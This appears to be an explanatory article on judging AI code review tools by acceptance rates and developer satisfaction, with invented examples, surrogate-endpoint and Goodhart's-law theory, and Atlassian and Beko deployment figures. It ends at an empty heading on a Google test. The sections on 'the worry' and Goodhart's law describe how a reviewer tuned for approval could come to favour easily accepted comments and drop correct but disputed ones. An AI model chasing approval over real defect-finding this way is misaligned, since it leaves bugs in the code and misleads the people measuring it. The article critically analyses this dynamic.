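# Suggestion acceptance rates and developer satisfaction as measures of AI code review tools

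## AI code review and the signals used to judge it

AI code review is the use of a language model to read and comment on a proposed change to a program before it joins the main code. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) traces code review from the formal inspection meetings of the 1970s, through patches that open-source developers posted to mailing lists, to the web-based workflow popularised by GitHub, a site launched in 2008 where developers store and discuss code. People wrote most of the comments in all those settings, but software now writes many of them. GitHub says in *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting* that its own tool, Copilot code review, accounts for more than one in five code reviews on the site, and that over 12,000 organisations run it automatically on every proposed change.

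People who build or buy AI code review tools need a way to tell whether the tools' comments are good. The best evidence would be the number of bugs kept out of the finished product, but a missed bug can take months to surface. Toolmakers therefore mostly track whether developers change the code soon after a comment appears, how they rate the comment, and how quickly they merge. These are surrogate measures, which are available quickly and stand in for the slower outcome that matters. A tool can do well on them without catching more bugs, because developers can agree with a comment for reasons that have little to do with how serious the problem is.

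### One pull request, from submission to merge

In an invented example, Dana works on the software for an online shop. When the software sends a refund request to the shop's payment company and the request times out, it doesn't try again, and customers complain. Dana writes a change that makes the software retry up to three times. She submits it as a pull request, a proposed set of code changes that colleagues review before anyone merges it into the main code.

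*A Survey of Code Review Benchmarks and Evaluation Practices* (Khan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the typical review of a code change. Someone decides how urgently the change needs attention, and the reviewers gather background on what it does and why. They then examine the code and leave comments. The author revises the code, automated tests usually run on the new version, and the cycle repeats until the reviewers accept the change and it goes into the main code.

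Shortly after the pull request opens, the AI reviewer posts two review comments, which are remarks attached to particular lines. In the first, it suggests renaming the variable `n` to `attemptsLeft` for clarity. This comment is an inline suggestion because it includes the replacement code, which Dana can apply with one click. In the second, attached to the line that sends the refund request, the reviewer warns that a timeout does not prove the refund failed. If the payment company paid the customer but its reply was lost, a second attempt will pay the customer twice, so every attempt should carry the same request number.

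Two comments is below Copilot's average, which GitHub puts at about 5.1 per review, though the tool posts nothing in 29% of reviews. Dana's colleague Tom also reads the change. Once he approves it, Dana merges it, and any bug still in the code becomes an escaped defect, one that passed review and is found only later.

### What review is for

The comment about double refunds is a functional comment because it concerns code that behaves wrongly. The one about the variable name is an evolvability comment, which concerns readability, naming, structure or documentation and leaves behaviour unchanged. Developers want both kinds from a review. In *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, Bacchelli and Bird asked Microsoft staff why they review code. Of the 873 programmers and testers who answered, 44% gave finding defects as their top reason, and 39% gave code improvement,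 which includes readability, consistency and the removal of dead code. Respondents also named finding better solutions, sharing knowledge within the team, and knowing what colleagues were changing.

The purposes of code review overlap. *Peer Code Review in Research Software Development* (2025), a survey of engineers who write software for scientists, found that 62.3% strongly agreed and 29.5% somewhat agreed that review makes code more maintainable. The second most common explanation they gave was that review shares knowledge, since at least one more person understands the code afterward.

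Most code review findings concern how easy the code is to maintain rather than whether it works. The standard figure comes from Mäntylä and Lassenius (2009), in *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?*, who classified the findings of nine reviews at a software company and 23 reviews by students. They counted a defect as functional if it could make the system fail when the code runs, and as an evolvability defect if it made the code harder to understand, modify or extend, or less compliant with standards. Excluding false alarms, evolvability defects made up 77% of the industrial findings and 85% of the student ones. In *Modern Code Reviews in Open-Source Projects*, Beller, Bacchelli and colleagues (2014) classified more than 1,400 code changes that developers made during review in two open-source projects, ConQAT and GROMACS, and found a ratio of evolvability to functional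 changes close to 75:25.

Later writers often apply this finding to review comments. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026), for example, puts maintainability at roughly 75% of comments. This is slightly imprecise, because the two older studies counted defects and code changes, and many comments lead to neither. *Exploring the Potential of Large Language Models in Fine-Grained Review Comment Classification* (Nguyen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reprints Turzo and Bosu's breakdown of 1,828 comments. Its categories add up to about 54% for refactoring and documentation (evolvability) and 13% for functional problems; the rest are questions, design discussion, praise and false alarms. Excluding the rest, evolvability makes up about 80%, so the older figure holds up reasonably well for comments that ask for a change.

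Evolvability comments can still be useful. Mäntylä and Lassenius cite two experiments that compared pairs of systems with the same functions but different internal structures. Extending the software and fixing errors both took between 28% and 36% longer in the less evolvable system of each pair.

Comments about code improvement are easier to produce than comments about defects, and human reviewers already tend to favour them, even without a metric that encourages it. Bacchelli and Bird sorted 570 comments from Microsoft's reviews and found that 29% concerned code improvement and 14% concerned defects, most of them small logical errors. Their respondents said that finding defects requires more understanding of a change than any other purpose of review. One senior developer described reviews in which someone "commented on formatting while missing the fact that there were security issues".

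### What the platform logs

When Dana clicks to apply the new variable name, the platform logs the suggestion as applied. This signal links a comment to a change most directly, but only comments that contain replacement code can produce it.

Thread resolution is a looser signal, because the platform counts a discussion as closed once someone presses "Resolve conversation" under a comment, whether or not the code changed. In August 2026 GitHub (2026) added the option to give "Addressed", "Won't fix" or "Incorrect" as the reason for resolving a Copilot comment. The signal "comment marked incorrect" comes from the last option. "Won't fix" is a different kind of rejection, since a developer can choose it while agreeing that the comment is right.

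Another signal, commented line changed, requires no click. It records whether a later edit in the same pull request touches the lines under the comment. The software company Atlassian reports its version as a code resolution rate, the share of comments whose lines change afterwards. The signal can miss a fix made in another file, or count an edit made for an unrelated reason. Beller and colleagues found that 10–22% of the changes developers made during review were not prompted by a review comment; at ConQAT, the developers explained that authors made almost all of these on their own initiative. Even an edit that responds to the comment may not fix the problem. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026) separates whether a comment was useful from whether the concern behind it was fixed, because a useful comment can lead to an incomplete fix and a later change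 can undo a good one.

Readers can rate a comment by clicking thumbs up or thumbs down. After a thumbs down, GitHub shows a form where they can give a reason. Rating is optional, so the ratings cover only the comments that someone chose to rate.

Vendors use events like these to compute an acceptance rate, the share of posted comments that developers act on or mark as accepted. The rate depends heavily on which events count as acceptance, and also on what counts as a comment. GitHub warns that Copilot may repeat resolved or downvoted comments when it reviews a pull request again, so the same comment can be counted twice.

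Two more signals describe the pull request as a whole. Time to merge is the interval between opening and merging it, and the number of human comments excludes those written by tools. Both are hard to interpret. Fewer human comments may mean that the AI reviewer dealt with minor issues first, or that the human reviewers assumed someone had already checked the code. GitHub shows some awareness of the problem when it says it wants to ensure that "faster merges come from confident fixes, not less scrutiny".

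In the double refund example, Dana thinks the comment is wrong because she remembers that the payment company discards duplicate requests. It does, but only if the duplicates carry the same request number, and hers do not. She votes the comment down and writes a reply. Tom asks a question, they exchange replies until the next morning, and she resolves the thread as "Incorrect". Along the way, she adds an error message to the line the comment is on, and then she merges.

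| Signal | What the log shows for this comment | How a vendor might score it |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestion applied | Nothing; the comment contained no replacement code | Left out |
| Thread resolved | Yes | Success |
| Commented line changed | Yes, because of the error message | Success |
| Thumbs up or down | Down | Failure |
| Marked incorrect | Yes | Failure |
| Time to merge | Most of a day longer | Failure |
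| Human comments | Several more than usual | Failure, if the aim was to save human effort |

The review comment was correct, but the shop will still pay some customers twice. The comment counts as a success on two signals, but only by accident. The variable name suggestion mattered far less, yet the developer accepted it without argument.

Determining whether a comment is correct requires evidence beyond the log. Yang and colleagues gathered such evidence for comments on files that instruct AI coding agents. Their annotators looked first at whether the author later changed the flagged content, then at the replies (such as "good catch" or a correct rebuttal), and finally at whether the claim was true when checked against the code and documentation. They treated the first check as the strongest evidence and the last as the weakest. This ranking would work poorly for Dana's pull request, where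 only the last check gives the right answer for the right reason.

### The worry, and the case for the signals

Suppose the maker of an AI reviewer compares two versions every month and keeps the one with the better acceptance and satisfaction scores. A version that posts more comments about names and fewer about bugs such as double refunds will tend to win, even if nobody intends this. Over time, the tool may come to post comments that developers readily accept and drop those they dispute, including correct ones. Its scores would rise while the number of bugs it caught stayed flat or fell.

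This can happen only if acceptance depends on something besides correctness, and it plausibly does. A rename takes a second to check and is easy to apply, while a comment about lost replies from a payment company takes thought and implies that the author made a mistake. The maker must also use these signals to adjust the tool, and GitHub describes doing some of this. It tracks thumbs and whether developers resolve flagged issues before merging, and it justifies one switch to a more advanced model by citing a 6% rise in positive feedback, although reviews took 16% longer. But GitHub also tests Copilot against known code issues, which doesn't depend on developers' reactions, so approval isn't the only signal it uses. Kamalı and colleagues cite a finding that reviewers with AI help reported more low-severity issues and no additional high-severity ones. This is consistent with the worry but doesn't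 test it, since a tool could produce the same pattern without being tuned for approval.

Some evidence points the other way. In Turzo and Bosu's survey, as summarised by Nguyen and colleagues, practitioners rated the usefulness of different types of comment on a five-point scale. Functional defects scored highest, at 4.38, while remarks about whitespace and layout scored 2.92. If thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings followed those preferences, selecting on them would push a tool towards reporting defects. However, the respondents were rating categories rather than individual comments. Dana, who did not believe she was looking at a functional defect, would also put that category first.

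Defenders of these signals can argue that a review comment has no effect unless the author acts on it. According to GitHub's documentation, Copilot by default leaves a "Comment" review, which neither approves the pull request nor requests changes. The double-refund comment protected the shop no more than silence would have, because the author did not act on it. On this view, preventing a bug nearly always requires the author to accept a comment, so a version of the tool whose comments convince more authors will, other things equal, prevent more bugs.

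Developers also have limited attention for review comments. Nguyen and colleagues cite studies in which authors judged 20% to 44% of review comments "not useful". If the share is higher for an AI tool, a team will start skimming its comments and may well turn it off. GitHub says it aimed for thoroughness when it began building Copilot code review in 2024 and has since concluded that "silence is better than noise".

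Code authors are often right when they dispute a review comment. They usually know the code better than the reviewer, and in GROMACS the author and the reviewer together discarded 35% of the review suggestions. A dispute is some evidence that the comment is mistaken. If disputed comments are usually mistaken, a tool that drops them mostly removes errors.

How far to trust acceptance rates and developer satisfaction depends on how many rejected comments are correct and how much damage the bugs they identify do, neither of which any platform logs. Acceptance rates can at best indicate precision, the share of posted comments that are correct. They give no information about recall, the share of existing defects that the tool reports, because platforms record nothing when the tool doesn't post a comment.

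## What an acceptance rate can and cannot show

An acceptance rate is an average over comments of very different kinds. Researchers use it as well as vendors. *iCodeReviewer* (2025), a paper about a tool that looks for security problems in code, uses it to judge the practical value of the tool's comments. Splitting the average by type of comment shows what drives it:

acceptance rate = (share of type 1 × probability that developers accept type 1) + (share of type 2 × probability that developers accept type 2) + …

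A tool's maker can raise its overall acceptance rate by getting developers to accept a larger share of comments of a given type, perhaps by making those comments more accurate or better explained. The maker can also raise it by posting more of the types that developers already accept readily and fewer of the others, and readers can't tell from the published rate alone which of these happened.

### Two invented reviewers

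Suppose two AI reviewers each post 100 comments on the same 100 pull requests, which contain 40 defects. These numbers are hypothetical. Here, a "defect comment" is a functional comment that points to a real defect.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Readability comments posted | 90 | 40 |
| Readability comments accepted | 54 (60%) | 24 (60%) |
| Defect comments posted, all correct | 10 | 60 |
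| Defect comments accepted | 4 (40%) | 15 (25%) |
| Acceptance rate | 58% | 39% |
| Defects fixed | 4 | 15 |
| Defects left in the code | 36 | 25 |

Since there are only 40 defects, some of B's 60 defect comments must point to the same defect from different lines. If the 15 accepted ones fix 15 different defects and nobody finds the rest, A scores 19 points higher than B but fixes about a quarter as many defects. A real comparison would need many more pull requests, because chance can easily change counts this small.

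Most of the gap comes from the mix of comments. If B kept its own acceptance probability for each type of comment but posted A's mix, 90 readability comments to 10 defect comments, its rate would rise to 56.5%. That would close 17.5 points of the 19-point gap without B's comments becoming any more convincing. Starting from A gives a smaller figure: with B's mix, A's rate would fall to 48%, so the mix would account for 10 points, still more than half the gap.

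Publishing a separate rate for each type of comment would remove this distortion, but A would still score higher on defects, because developers accept 40% of its defect comments and only 25% of B's. A posted ten defect comments, quite possibly about the ten most obvious defects. The number of defects fixed depends on both how many defect comments a reviewer posts and how often developers accept them, and an acceptance rate leaves out the number posted.

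If B's maker adds a filter that drops every type of comment that developers accept less than half the time, B loses its 60 defect comments and keeps its 40 readability comments. Developers accept 24 of those 40, so B's acceptance rate rises to 60% while the number of defects fixed falls from 15 to 0. The same filter would also take A to a 60% acceptance rate and 0 fixed defects, and nobody could then tell the two reviewers apart.

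Even without a filter, any comment with a below-average chance of acceptance tends to lower the acceptance rate. B's rate is 39%, so adding a correct defect comment with a one-in-four chance of acceptance would tend to lower it, even though the comment might lead a developer to fix a defect. A real filter trained on acceptance would probably score individual comments instead of whole types, so it might keep the defect comments that developers find most convincing.

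The example assumes that developers accept defect comments less often than readability comments. If they accept defect comments more often, a toolmaker trying to raise its acceptance rate would post more of them. Developers may well accept them more often, since practitioners in the survey rated functional defects as the most useful kind of comment, but only measuring acceptance by comment type can show whether they do.

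The choice between A and B also depends on how much readability matters. A produces 30 more accepted readability comments than B, and B produces 11 more fixed defects, so B is the better reviewer for anyone who values a fixed defect at more than about 2.7 readability fixes (30 divided by 11). Fixing a double refund seems worth well over 2.7 variable renames, but an acceptance rate gives both kinds of fix equal weight.

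The formula for acceptance rate does not include the number of defects in the code. If the 100 pull requests contained 80 defects instead of 40, and A posted the same comments and developers accepted the same ones, its acceptance rate would still be 58%. Its recall would fall from 25% to 12.5%, assuming its ten defect comments concern ten different defects.

*CR-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI reviewers, measures recall and usefulness separately. Recall is the share of known bugs that a tool reports. The "usefulness rate" is the share of the tool's comments that report a known bug or make another valid suggestion. An acceptance rate resembles the usefulness rate, but it relies on developers' reactions instead of an evaluator's verdict. Neither rate accounts for the bugs a tool misses, and in *CR-Bench-v2* (2026) even the strongest systems detected only about a third of the known defects.

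### The case for the quieter reviewer

B leads to more fixes than A only if developers read its comments. Suppose B's 15 fixes come from a short trial in which developers read every comment. In daily use, they may tire of a tool whose comments they mostly reject, and start to skim. If they still accept a quarter of the defect comments they read, they must read 16 of B's 60, or about 27%, to match A's four fixes. If they read fewer than that, while still reading all of A's, A leads to more fixes.

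Attention could fall that steeply, since a team that switches B off reads none of its comments. B is also unusual in that all its defect comments are correct. A real tool that found as many defects would probably raise false alarms too. *CR-Bench* warns about tools that reach high recall through the volume of their output.

The argument supports counting fixed defects more than it supports the acceptance rate. If B's 15 fixes come from ordinary use, they already reflect the effect of skimming, and B still beats A by 15 to 4. The acceptance rate can also fall when a maker improves a tool by reducing noise. Suppose B's maker drops the 40 readability comments to save developers' attention. Developers then have 40% fewer comments to read and fix at least as many defects as before, yet B's acceptance rate falls from 39% to 25%.

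The rate is useful as a warning sign for a single tool whose mix of comments stays the same. If developers skim both kinds of comment equally, B's rate at the break-even point is about 10%, down from 39%. A maker who saw that drop would have good reason to investigate.

### Comments that developers never saw

When a tool drafts a comment and then holds it back, no developer reacts to it, so the log has no record of whether anyone would have accepted it. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, in which an earlier decision determines which outcomes they can observe. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of bail, where researchers can observe whether a defendant fails to return to court only if the judge released them. Medicine has a closely related problem called verification bias. According to *Target Recoverability under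 Selective Labels* (2026), it can distort estimates of a diagnostic test's accuracy when doctors establish the true diagnosis only for patients they selected for a definitive test.

The missing outcomes make some comparisons much harder than others. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls working for a company that wanted to know whether machine learning could improve its decisions on small loans. If loan officers approved an applicant whom the AI system would have turned down, the repayment records showed whether the approval was right, but if they turned down an applicant whom the system would have approved, there was no repayment to check.

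Old data can therefore be used to test a stricter lender but not a more generous one, and the same holds for review comments. B's maker can estimate the effect of a stricter filter by deleting comments from the log and recalculating, but the log doesn't show how developers would have responded to comments B never posted. Suppose B drafted 50 further comments and held them back. From the log alone, B's maker could conclude only that the acceptance rate with those comments included would be between 26% (39 out of 150, if developers rejected them all) and 59% (89 out of 150, if developers accepted them all).

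This probably biases development towards tools that comment less. A maker can use existing data to show that a filter would have raised the acceptance rate, but can show the value of additional comments about defects only by posting them and waiting for the results.

Even the estimate for the stricter filter assumes that developers would treat the remaining comments as they did before. The method D'Amour describes requires the outcome in each case to be independent of the decisions in other cases. This assumption is fairly reasonable for loans but doubtful for review comments, because the argument for a quieter tool is that developers will read the remaining comments more carefully.

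Lenders also eventually learn whether their borrowers repaid, whereas B's maker learns only what developers thought of the comments. Developers can be mistaken, as Dana was about the double refund.

Randomisation helps with part of this. D'Amour explains how Ben-Michael and colleagues use randomised trials of two live systems to narrow the range of possible results for a third system that nobody has deployed. A toolmaker could more simply post every drafted comment on a random sample of pull requests, then use that sample to evaluate stricter versions of the tool. Some developers would find this annoying, and it would miss defects on which the tool drafted no comment. Finding those requires evidence from outside the log, such as bugs that turn up later.

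### When a quick measure can replace a slow one

Medical researchers have studied surrogate measures for decades, partly because some of them failed badly. *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials* (Fleming and DeMets, 1996) describes a classic failure. Patients with ventricular arrhythmia, a type of irregular heartbeat, have almost four times the usual risk of death from cardiac complications. Three drugs suppressed the arrhythmia, and the US regulator approved them for severe cases. More than 200,000 Americans a year eventually took them, although nobody had tested whether they saved lives. When a randomised trial tested two of the drugs in patients who had had heart attacks, 63 patients taking the drugs died, compared with 26 taking the matching placebo. Fleming and DeMets conclude that a measure's correlation with an outcome does not make it a valid substitute for that outcome.

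Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, had already proposed a stricter standard. A valid surrogate must let researchers test whether two treatments differ on the true outcome by testing whether they differ on the surrogate. To make this usable, Prentice required the surrogate to carry some information about the true outcome, and also to capture the whole relationship between treatment and outcome. Leaving aside the timing of events, which Prentice's version includes, the second requirement is:

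probability of the outcome, given the surrogate and the treatment = probability of the outcome, given the surrogate alone

In code review, the treatment is the choice of AI reviewer, the surrogate is acceptance, and the outcome is the number of escaped defects. The criterion holds if, among pull requests with the same acceptance, the number of escaped defects does not depend on which reviewer commented. A and B violate it because an accepted comment from A fixes 0.07 defects on average (4 out of 58), while an accepted comment from B fixes 0.38 (15 out of 39).

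Prentice stressed that a surrogate's validity depends on which treatments researchers want to compare. Blood pressure may be a good surrogate for heart disease when comparing two blood pressure drugs, but probably not when comparing two cholesterol drugs.

Acceptance can be a reasonable surrogate in a similarly narrow comparison. Suppose B's maker rewrites the tool's explanations without changing which problems it raises, and developers now accept 21 of its 60 defect comments instead of 15. The acceptance rate rises from 39% to 45%, and developers fix six more defects. The rate rises with the number of defects fixed because the mix of comments stays the same and all the defect comments are correct. With a less accurate reviewer, better wording might also persuade developers to accept wrong comments.

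*Does the Prentice criterion validate surrogate endpoints?* shows that when a surrogate meets Prentice's main criterion, any treatment that affects the true outcome also affects the surrogate. A treatment that affects the surrogate may still have no effect on the true outcome, so even if acceptance rate met the criterion, a vendor could not rely on that to argue that a higher acceptance rate means fewer bugs. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, a guideline for writing up trials, calls Prentice's criteria conceptually important but of limited use in practice. One difficulty is that checking them requires data on the true outcome, which people use surrogates to avoid collecting.

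Fleming and DeMets list several ways a surrogate can fail. In the one they consider most important, the treatment affects the true outcome through an unintended mechanism unrelated to the surrogate. For an AI reviewer, an obvious candidate is its effect on human reviewers. If Tom reads Dana's change less carefully because the tool has already commented on it, more defects may escape even if Dana accepts every comment.

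A surrogate can mislead even without such a side effect. *Criteria for surrogate end points* (Chen and colleagues) defines the surrogate paradox, in which a treatment improves the surrogate and the surrogate improves the true outcome, yet the treatment makes the true outcome worse. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (Yin, Liu and colleagues, 2016) works through an example with invented probabilities for a heart drug, in which the patients fall into two groups that the researchers cannot tell apart.

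| | Group 1 (30% of patients) | Group 2 (70% of patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia suppressed without the drug | 98% | 2% |
| Arrhythmia suppressed with the drug | 79% | 99% |
| Survival if the arrhythmia continues | 0% | 98% |
| Survival if the arrhythmia stops | 98% | 99% |

The drug raises the share of patients with suppressed arrhythmia by 62 percentage points. Suppression raises survival by 30 points on average. Yet the drug lowers survival by about 5 points, because it suppresses arrhythmia mainly in patients who would have survived anyway and does so less often in patients whose lives depend on it.

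Replacing reviewer B with reviewer A has a similar effect. The team gains 30 accepted comments about readability, which hardly affect whether the software works, and loses 11 that would have fixed defects. The reversal is easier to produce in code review than in medicine because an AI reviewer determines its own mix of comments, whereas the two groups of patients exist before anyone takes the drug.

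*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) gives three conditions, from earlier work by Parast and colleagues, that together rule out the paradox. Better values of the surrogate must go with better outcomes. The treatment must not make good values of the surrogate less likely. Among cases with the same surrogate value, those that receive the treatment must do at least as well as those that do not. A switch from B to A violates the last condition because A fixes fewer defects for the same number of accepted comments. A team cannot detect this from acceptance data, since the check requires counts of escaped defects.

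### Goodhart's law

Acceptance rates become less reliable when a tool's makers use them to steer its development. This is an example of Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy in 1975, said that a pattern in past data "will tend to collapse" once someone tries to use it for control. In an account reproduced in the blog post *goodharts law* (2018), he recalls that the relationships policymakers relied on seemed to break down most severely for the measures they had chosen as targets.

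*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes regressional, causal, adversarial and extremal mechanisms. All four could affect an acceptance rate, though not equally.

Regressional Goodhart affects every imperfect measure. In the simplest model, the measure equals the goal plus random noise, so choosing the highest score selects partly for noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Similarly, a toolmaker who keeps the version with the highest acceptance rate selects partly for quality and partly for whatever else makes developers click "accept". In the simple model, the chosen version is worse than its score suggests, but versions with higher scores are still better on average.

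That reassurance depends on how common extreme errors are in the measure. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) shows that if extreme errors are common enough compared with extreme values of the goal, the measure and the goal are negatively correlated among the top scores. It is unclear how far this applies to an acceptance rate, because the rate cannot exceed 100%.

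Causal Goodhart occurs when a feature correlates with quality but does not cause it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the example of a system that scores a language model's answers. If informative answers tend to be long, the system may learn to favour length, and selecting on its scores then yields longer answers that are no better. Similarly, if correct code review comments usually sound confident, a tool's maker who selects for acceptance may get comments that sound more confident but are not correct more often.

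Adversarial Goodhart occurs when someone with a stake in a measure manipulates it. Manheim and Garrabrant retell the story, possibly a legend, that British authorities in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to collect it. Similarly, a developer whose manager tracks responses to AI comments could accept harmless renames to look diligent, and a vendor could define acceptance generously.

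Extremal Goodhart is probably the most serious form for AI reviewers, because it can follow a period in which the measure works well. It occurs when selection pushes a system beyond the range in which the measure tracked the goal. Suppose an early version of B also posts 50 false alarms, all of which developers reject. Its acceptance rate is 39 out of 150, or 26%. When the maker removes the false alarms, the rate rises to 39% and no fixes are lost. Anyone who checked then would conclude that acceptance was a good guide to quality. If the maker then removes the defect comments too, the rate rises to 60%, but 15 more defects stay in the code. The maker could not tell from the log where to stop, because a developer's rejection of a false alarm looks the same there as Dana's rejection of the double refund warning.

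## Acceptance and speed figures from company deployments

Several companies have published acceptance rates for AI reviewers in daily use, and some also report how quickly pull requests merged. One of the most detailed accounts comes from Atlassian, which makes the project-tracking tool Jira and the code-hosting site Bitbucket. *RovoDev Code Reviewer* (Tantithamthavorn, Zou and colleagues, 2026), written entirely by Atlassian staff, describes a tool that drafts comments with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a general-purpose language model. A second model removes drafts that don't fit the code, and a third removes those unlikely to lead to a code change. The study measures how often comments lead to code changes, so the tool's comments have already been filtered for the outcome being measured.

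### What Atlassian counted

The study reports that RovoDev posted over 54,000 comments in more than 1,900 code repositories in the year to June 2025, an average of 2.1 per pull request. These numbers are hard to reconcile with the study's analysis of merge times, which covers 43,633 pull requests with RovoDev comments, most of them from the same period. At 2.1 comments each, those pull requests alone would have about 92,000. *HalluJudge* (2026), which uses comments from the same tool, reports more than 40,000 comments a month. The rates below could still be right, but it is unclear how many comments they cover.

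Atlassian's code resolution rate counts a comment as resolved if the next commit (the next saved batch of edits) changes the commented lines and resolves the issue, but the paper describes no check that the change resolved it. By this measure, developers resolved 38.7% of RovoDev's comments and 44.45% of human reviewers' comments.

Both percentages come from 10–15 July 2025, the last six days of a year of data, and are reported without a margin of error. If RovoDev posted 54,000 comments a year, six days would yield about 900, and chance could move its rate by about three percentage points in either direction. A gap of under six points over those days is therefore weak evidence of the size of the usual gap. Atlassian's *What is Rovo Dev Code Reviews?* gives similar rates, 36% to 43%, for the types of comment that developers resolve most often.

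### Faster merges and fewer human comments

The study also compared pull requests with and without RovoDev comments between January and July 2025. Its time-to-merge measure also counted a pull request as merged if it reached the end of the build process.

| | With RovoDev comments | Without RovoDev comments |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 43,633 | 42,981 |
| A quarter merged within | 1.06 hours | 2.40 hours |
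| Half merged within (the median) | 14.35 hours | 20.73 hours |
| Three quarters merged within | 47.67 hours | 73.25 hours |
| Average number of human comments | 2.87 | 4.45 |

The median is 31% lower with RovoDev comments, and the number of human comments is 36% lower. Both differences are far too large to be chance, but pull requests were not assigned to the two groups at random. RovoDev was active in all these repositories, so a pull request was in the second group because the tool posted nothing on it. Whatever led the tool to post nothing may also have affected how long the review took.

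An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose RovoDev has no effect, routine changes take 10 hours and attract two human comments, and difficult ones take 30 hours and attract six. If 80% of the pull requests with RovoDev comments are routine, they average 14 hours and 2.8 human comments. If only 40% of the pull requests without them are routine, those average 22 hours and 4.4 human comments. The different mix of routine and difficult changes would be enough to nearly reproduce Atlassian's figures.

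Such sorting is plausible, because a filter that favours comments likely to prompt an edit may favour pull requests with simple problems. Sorting could also make the tool look worse, since a one-line change may merge within minutes and give the tool nothing to comment on. The comparison included only repositories with modest activity, but did not adjust for the size or difficulty of individual pull requests.

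To address this kind of bias, they added an interrupted time series, which compares a measure before and after a known date. They took the median time to merge in each of 77 weeks, from 52 weeks before Atlassian enabled the tool widely to 24 weeks after. They then fitted a regression with a variable that switches from 0 to 1 at that date:

median time to merge = baseline + change × (0 before, 1 after) + error

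This is an improvement because each week's median includes pull requests on which the tool posted nothing, so the tool's choice of where to comment can no longer create the difference. The authors report a statistically significant drop in time to merge, and another in human comments (p = 0.013). They don't state how large either drop was, in hours or comments, so the analysis doesn't confirm the 31% and 36% figures.

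The before-and-after comparison has other weaknesses. The paper mentions no term for an existing trend, and without one, a steady decline would look like an effect of the tool. The middle of the "before" period is about 38 weeks earlier than the middle of the "after" period, so a fall of ten minutes a week would produce a drop of over six hours. The comparison also lacks a group of repositories that never had the tool, which could show whether merging sped up everywhere for another reason. Some teams were already using RovoDev during the "before" year, which probably makes a real effect look smaller.

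### Less work or less scrutiny

Even if the tool caused the fall in human comments, the fall could reflect either a lighter workload for reviewers, which is how the authors treat it, or less careful reading. In Dana's pull request, the same drop would appear whether Tom skipped a remark about `n` because the tool had already made it or did not read the refund code at all.

Developers don't seem to receive fewer comments on their pull requests. With RovoDev, each pull request gets about 5 comments, 2.1 from the tool and 2.87 from humans, compared with 4.45 without it. At the July resolution rates, developers would resolve about 2.1 comments per pull request with the tool and 2.0 without it. On this rough estimate, almost the same number of comments lead to changes, but a language model now writes many of them. Whether that is a good trade depends on which comments human reviewers no longer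 write.

Another of the study's results casts some doubt on the idea that RovoDev mainly saves reviewers from writing the same comments themselves. In a test on 1,468 old pull requests, only 7% received at least one RovoDev comment that matched a human reviewer's in both location and meaning. However, the test relied on a language model to judge similarity, and reviewers who see a pull request's author busy with RovoDev's comments might hold back minor remarks of a different kind.

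The study reports only the total number of human comments. Sorting the comments from before and after the launch by type would help distinguish the two explanations. If comments about names and layout disappeared while functional comments held steady, reviewers probably had less routine work.

The study also does not report escaped defects, so it doesn't show whether more or fewer bugs reached Atlassian's products after reviews became faster and human comments fewer. The authors claim that RovoDev improves software quality, but their evidence is feedback from engineers, one of whom said it caught a typo "which could have broken the functionality".

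### Higher acceptance and slower merges at Beko

*Automated Code Review In Practice* (Cihan, Haratian and colleagues, 2024) studied a reviewer built on GPT-4 in three projects at Beko, a home-appliance manufacturer with its own software division. Developers labelled 73.8% of the tool's comments "Resolved", nearly twice Atlassian's rate, but the average time to close a pull request rose from 5 hours 52 minutes to 8 hours 20 minutes. These results are now historical, since both the model and the tool are several generations old.

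The rate comes from labels that authors had to choose before merging. "Resolved" meant they had implemented the suggestion, "Won't fix" meant the comment was wrong or impossible to implement, and "Closed" covered other reasons for not acting. The figure covers 1,408 comments on merged pull requests and excludes any still marked active or pending.

An author in a hurry could choose "Resolved" without changing anything, as the study acknowledges. It reports 88 commits made after the tool's comments but before any human comment, and 69 made after a human reviewer had commented, a total of 157 commits against roughly 1,040 comments labelled "Resolved". One commit can deal with several comments, so the gap doesn't prove that the labels are wrong, but it is good reason not to read 73.8% as the share of problems fixed.

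The average also hides large differences between the projects.

| | Time to close, before | Time to close, after | Human comments per pull request, before | Human comments per pull request, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project 1 | 2 h 48 min | 4 h 38 min | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| Project 2 | 6 h 06 min | 3 h 07 min | 0.37 | 0.08 |
| Project 3 | 20 h 22 min | 30 h 51 min | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| All three | 5 h 52 min | 8 h 20 min | 0.31 | 0.28 |

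Project 2 had faster closing and fewer human comments, as Atlassian did, while Project 1 had slower closing and more human comments. Acceptance doesn't explain the pattern, because closing slowed both in Project 3, where authors labelled 90% of comments "Resolved", and in Project 1, where they labelled 55%. The overall fall in human comments was not statistically significant.

As at Atlassian, this was a before-and-after comparison without a control group. Part of the "after" period fell in the summer holidays, and the labelling rule gave authors another task before merging. The tool averaged 3.65 comments per pull request, and even wrong comments take time to read.

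Cihan and colleagues suggest that closing took longer partly because developers were fixing problems the tool had found, which might mean better code. In the Atlassian study, a shorter time to merge is treated as an improvement. Either interpretation could be right for the company concerned. But if both faster and slower merging can be counted as benefits, time to merge is weak evidence of quality without a count of the defects that got through. It is still a fair measure of delay, which is a real problem for developers.

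### A randomised test at Google

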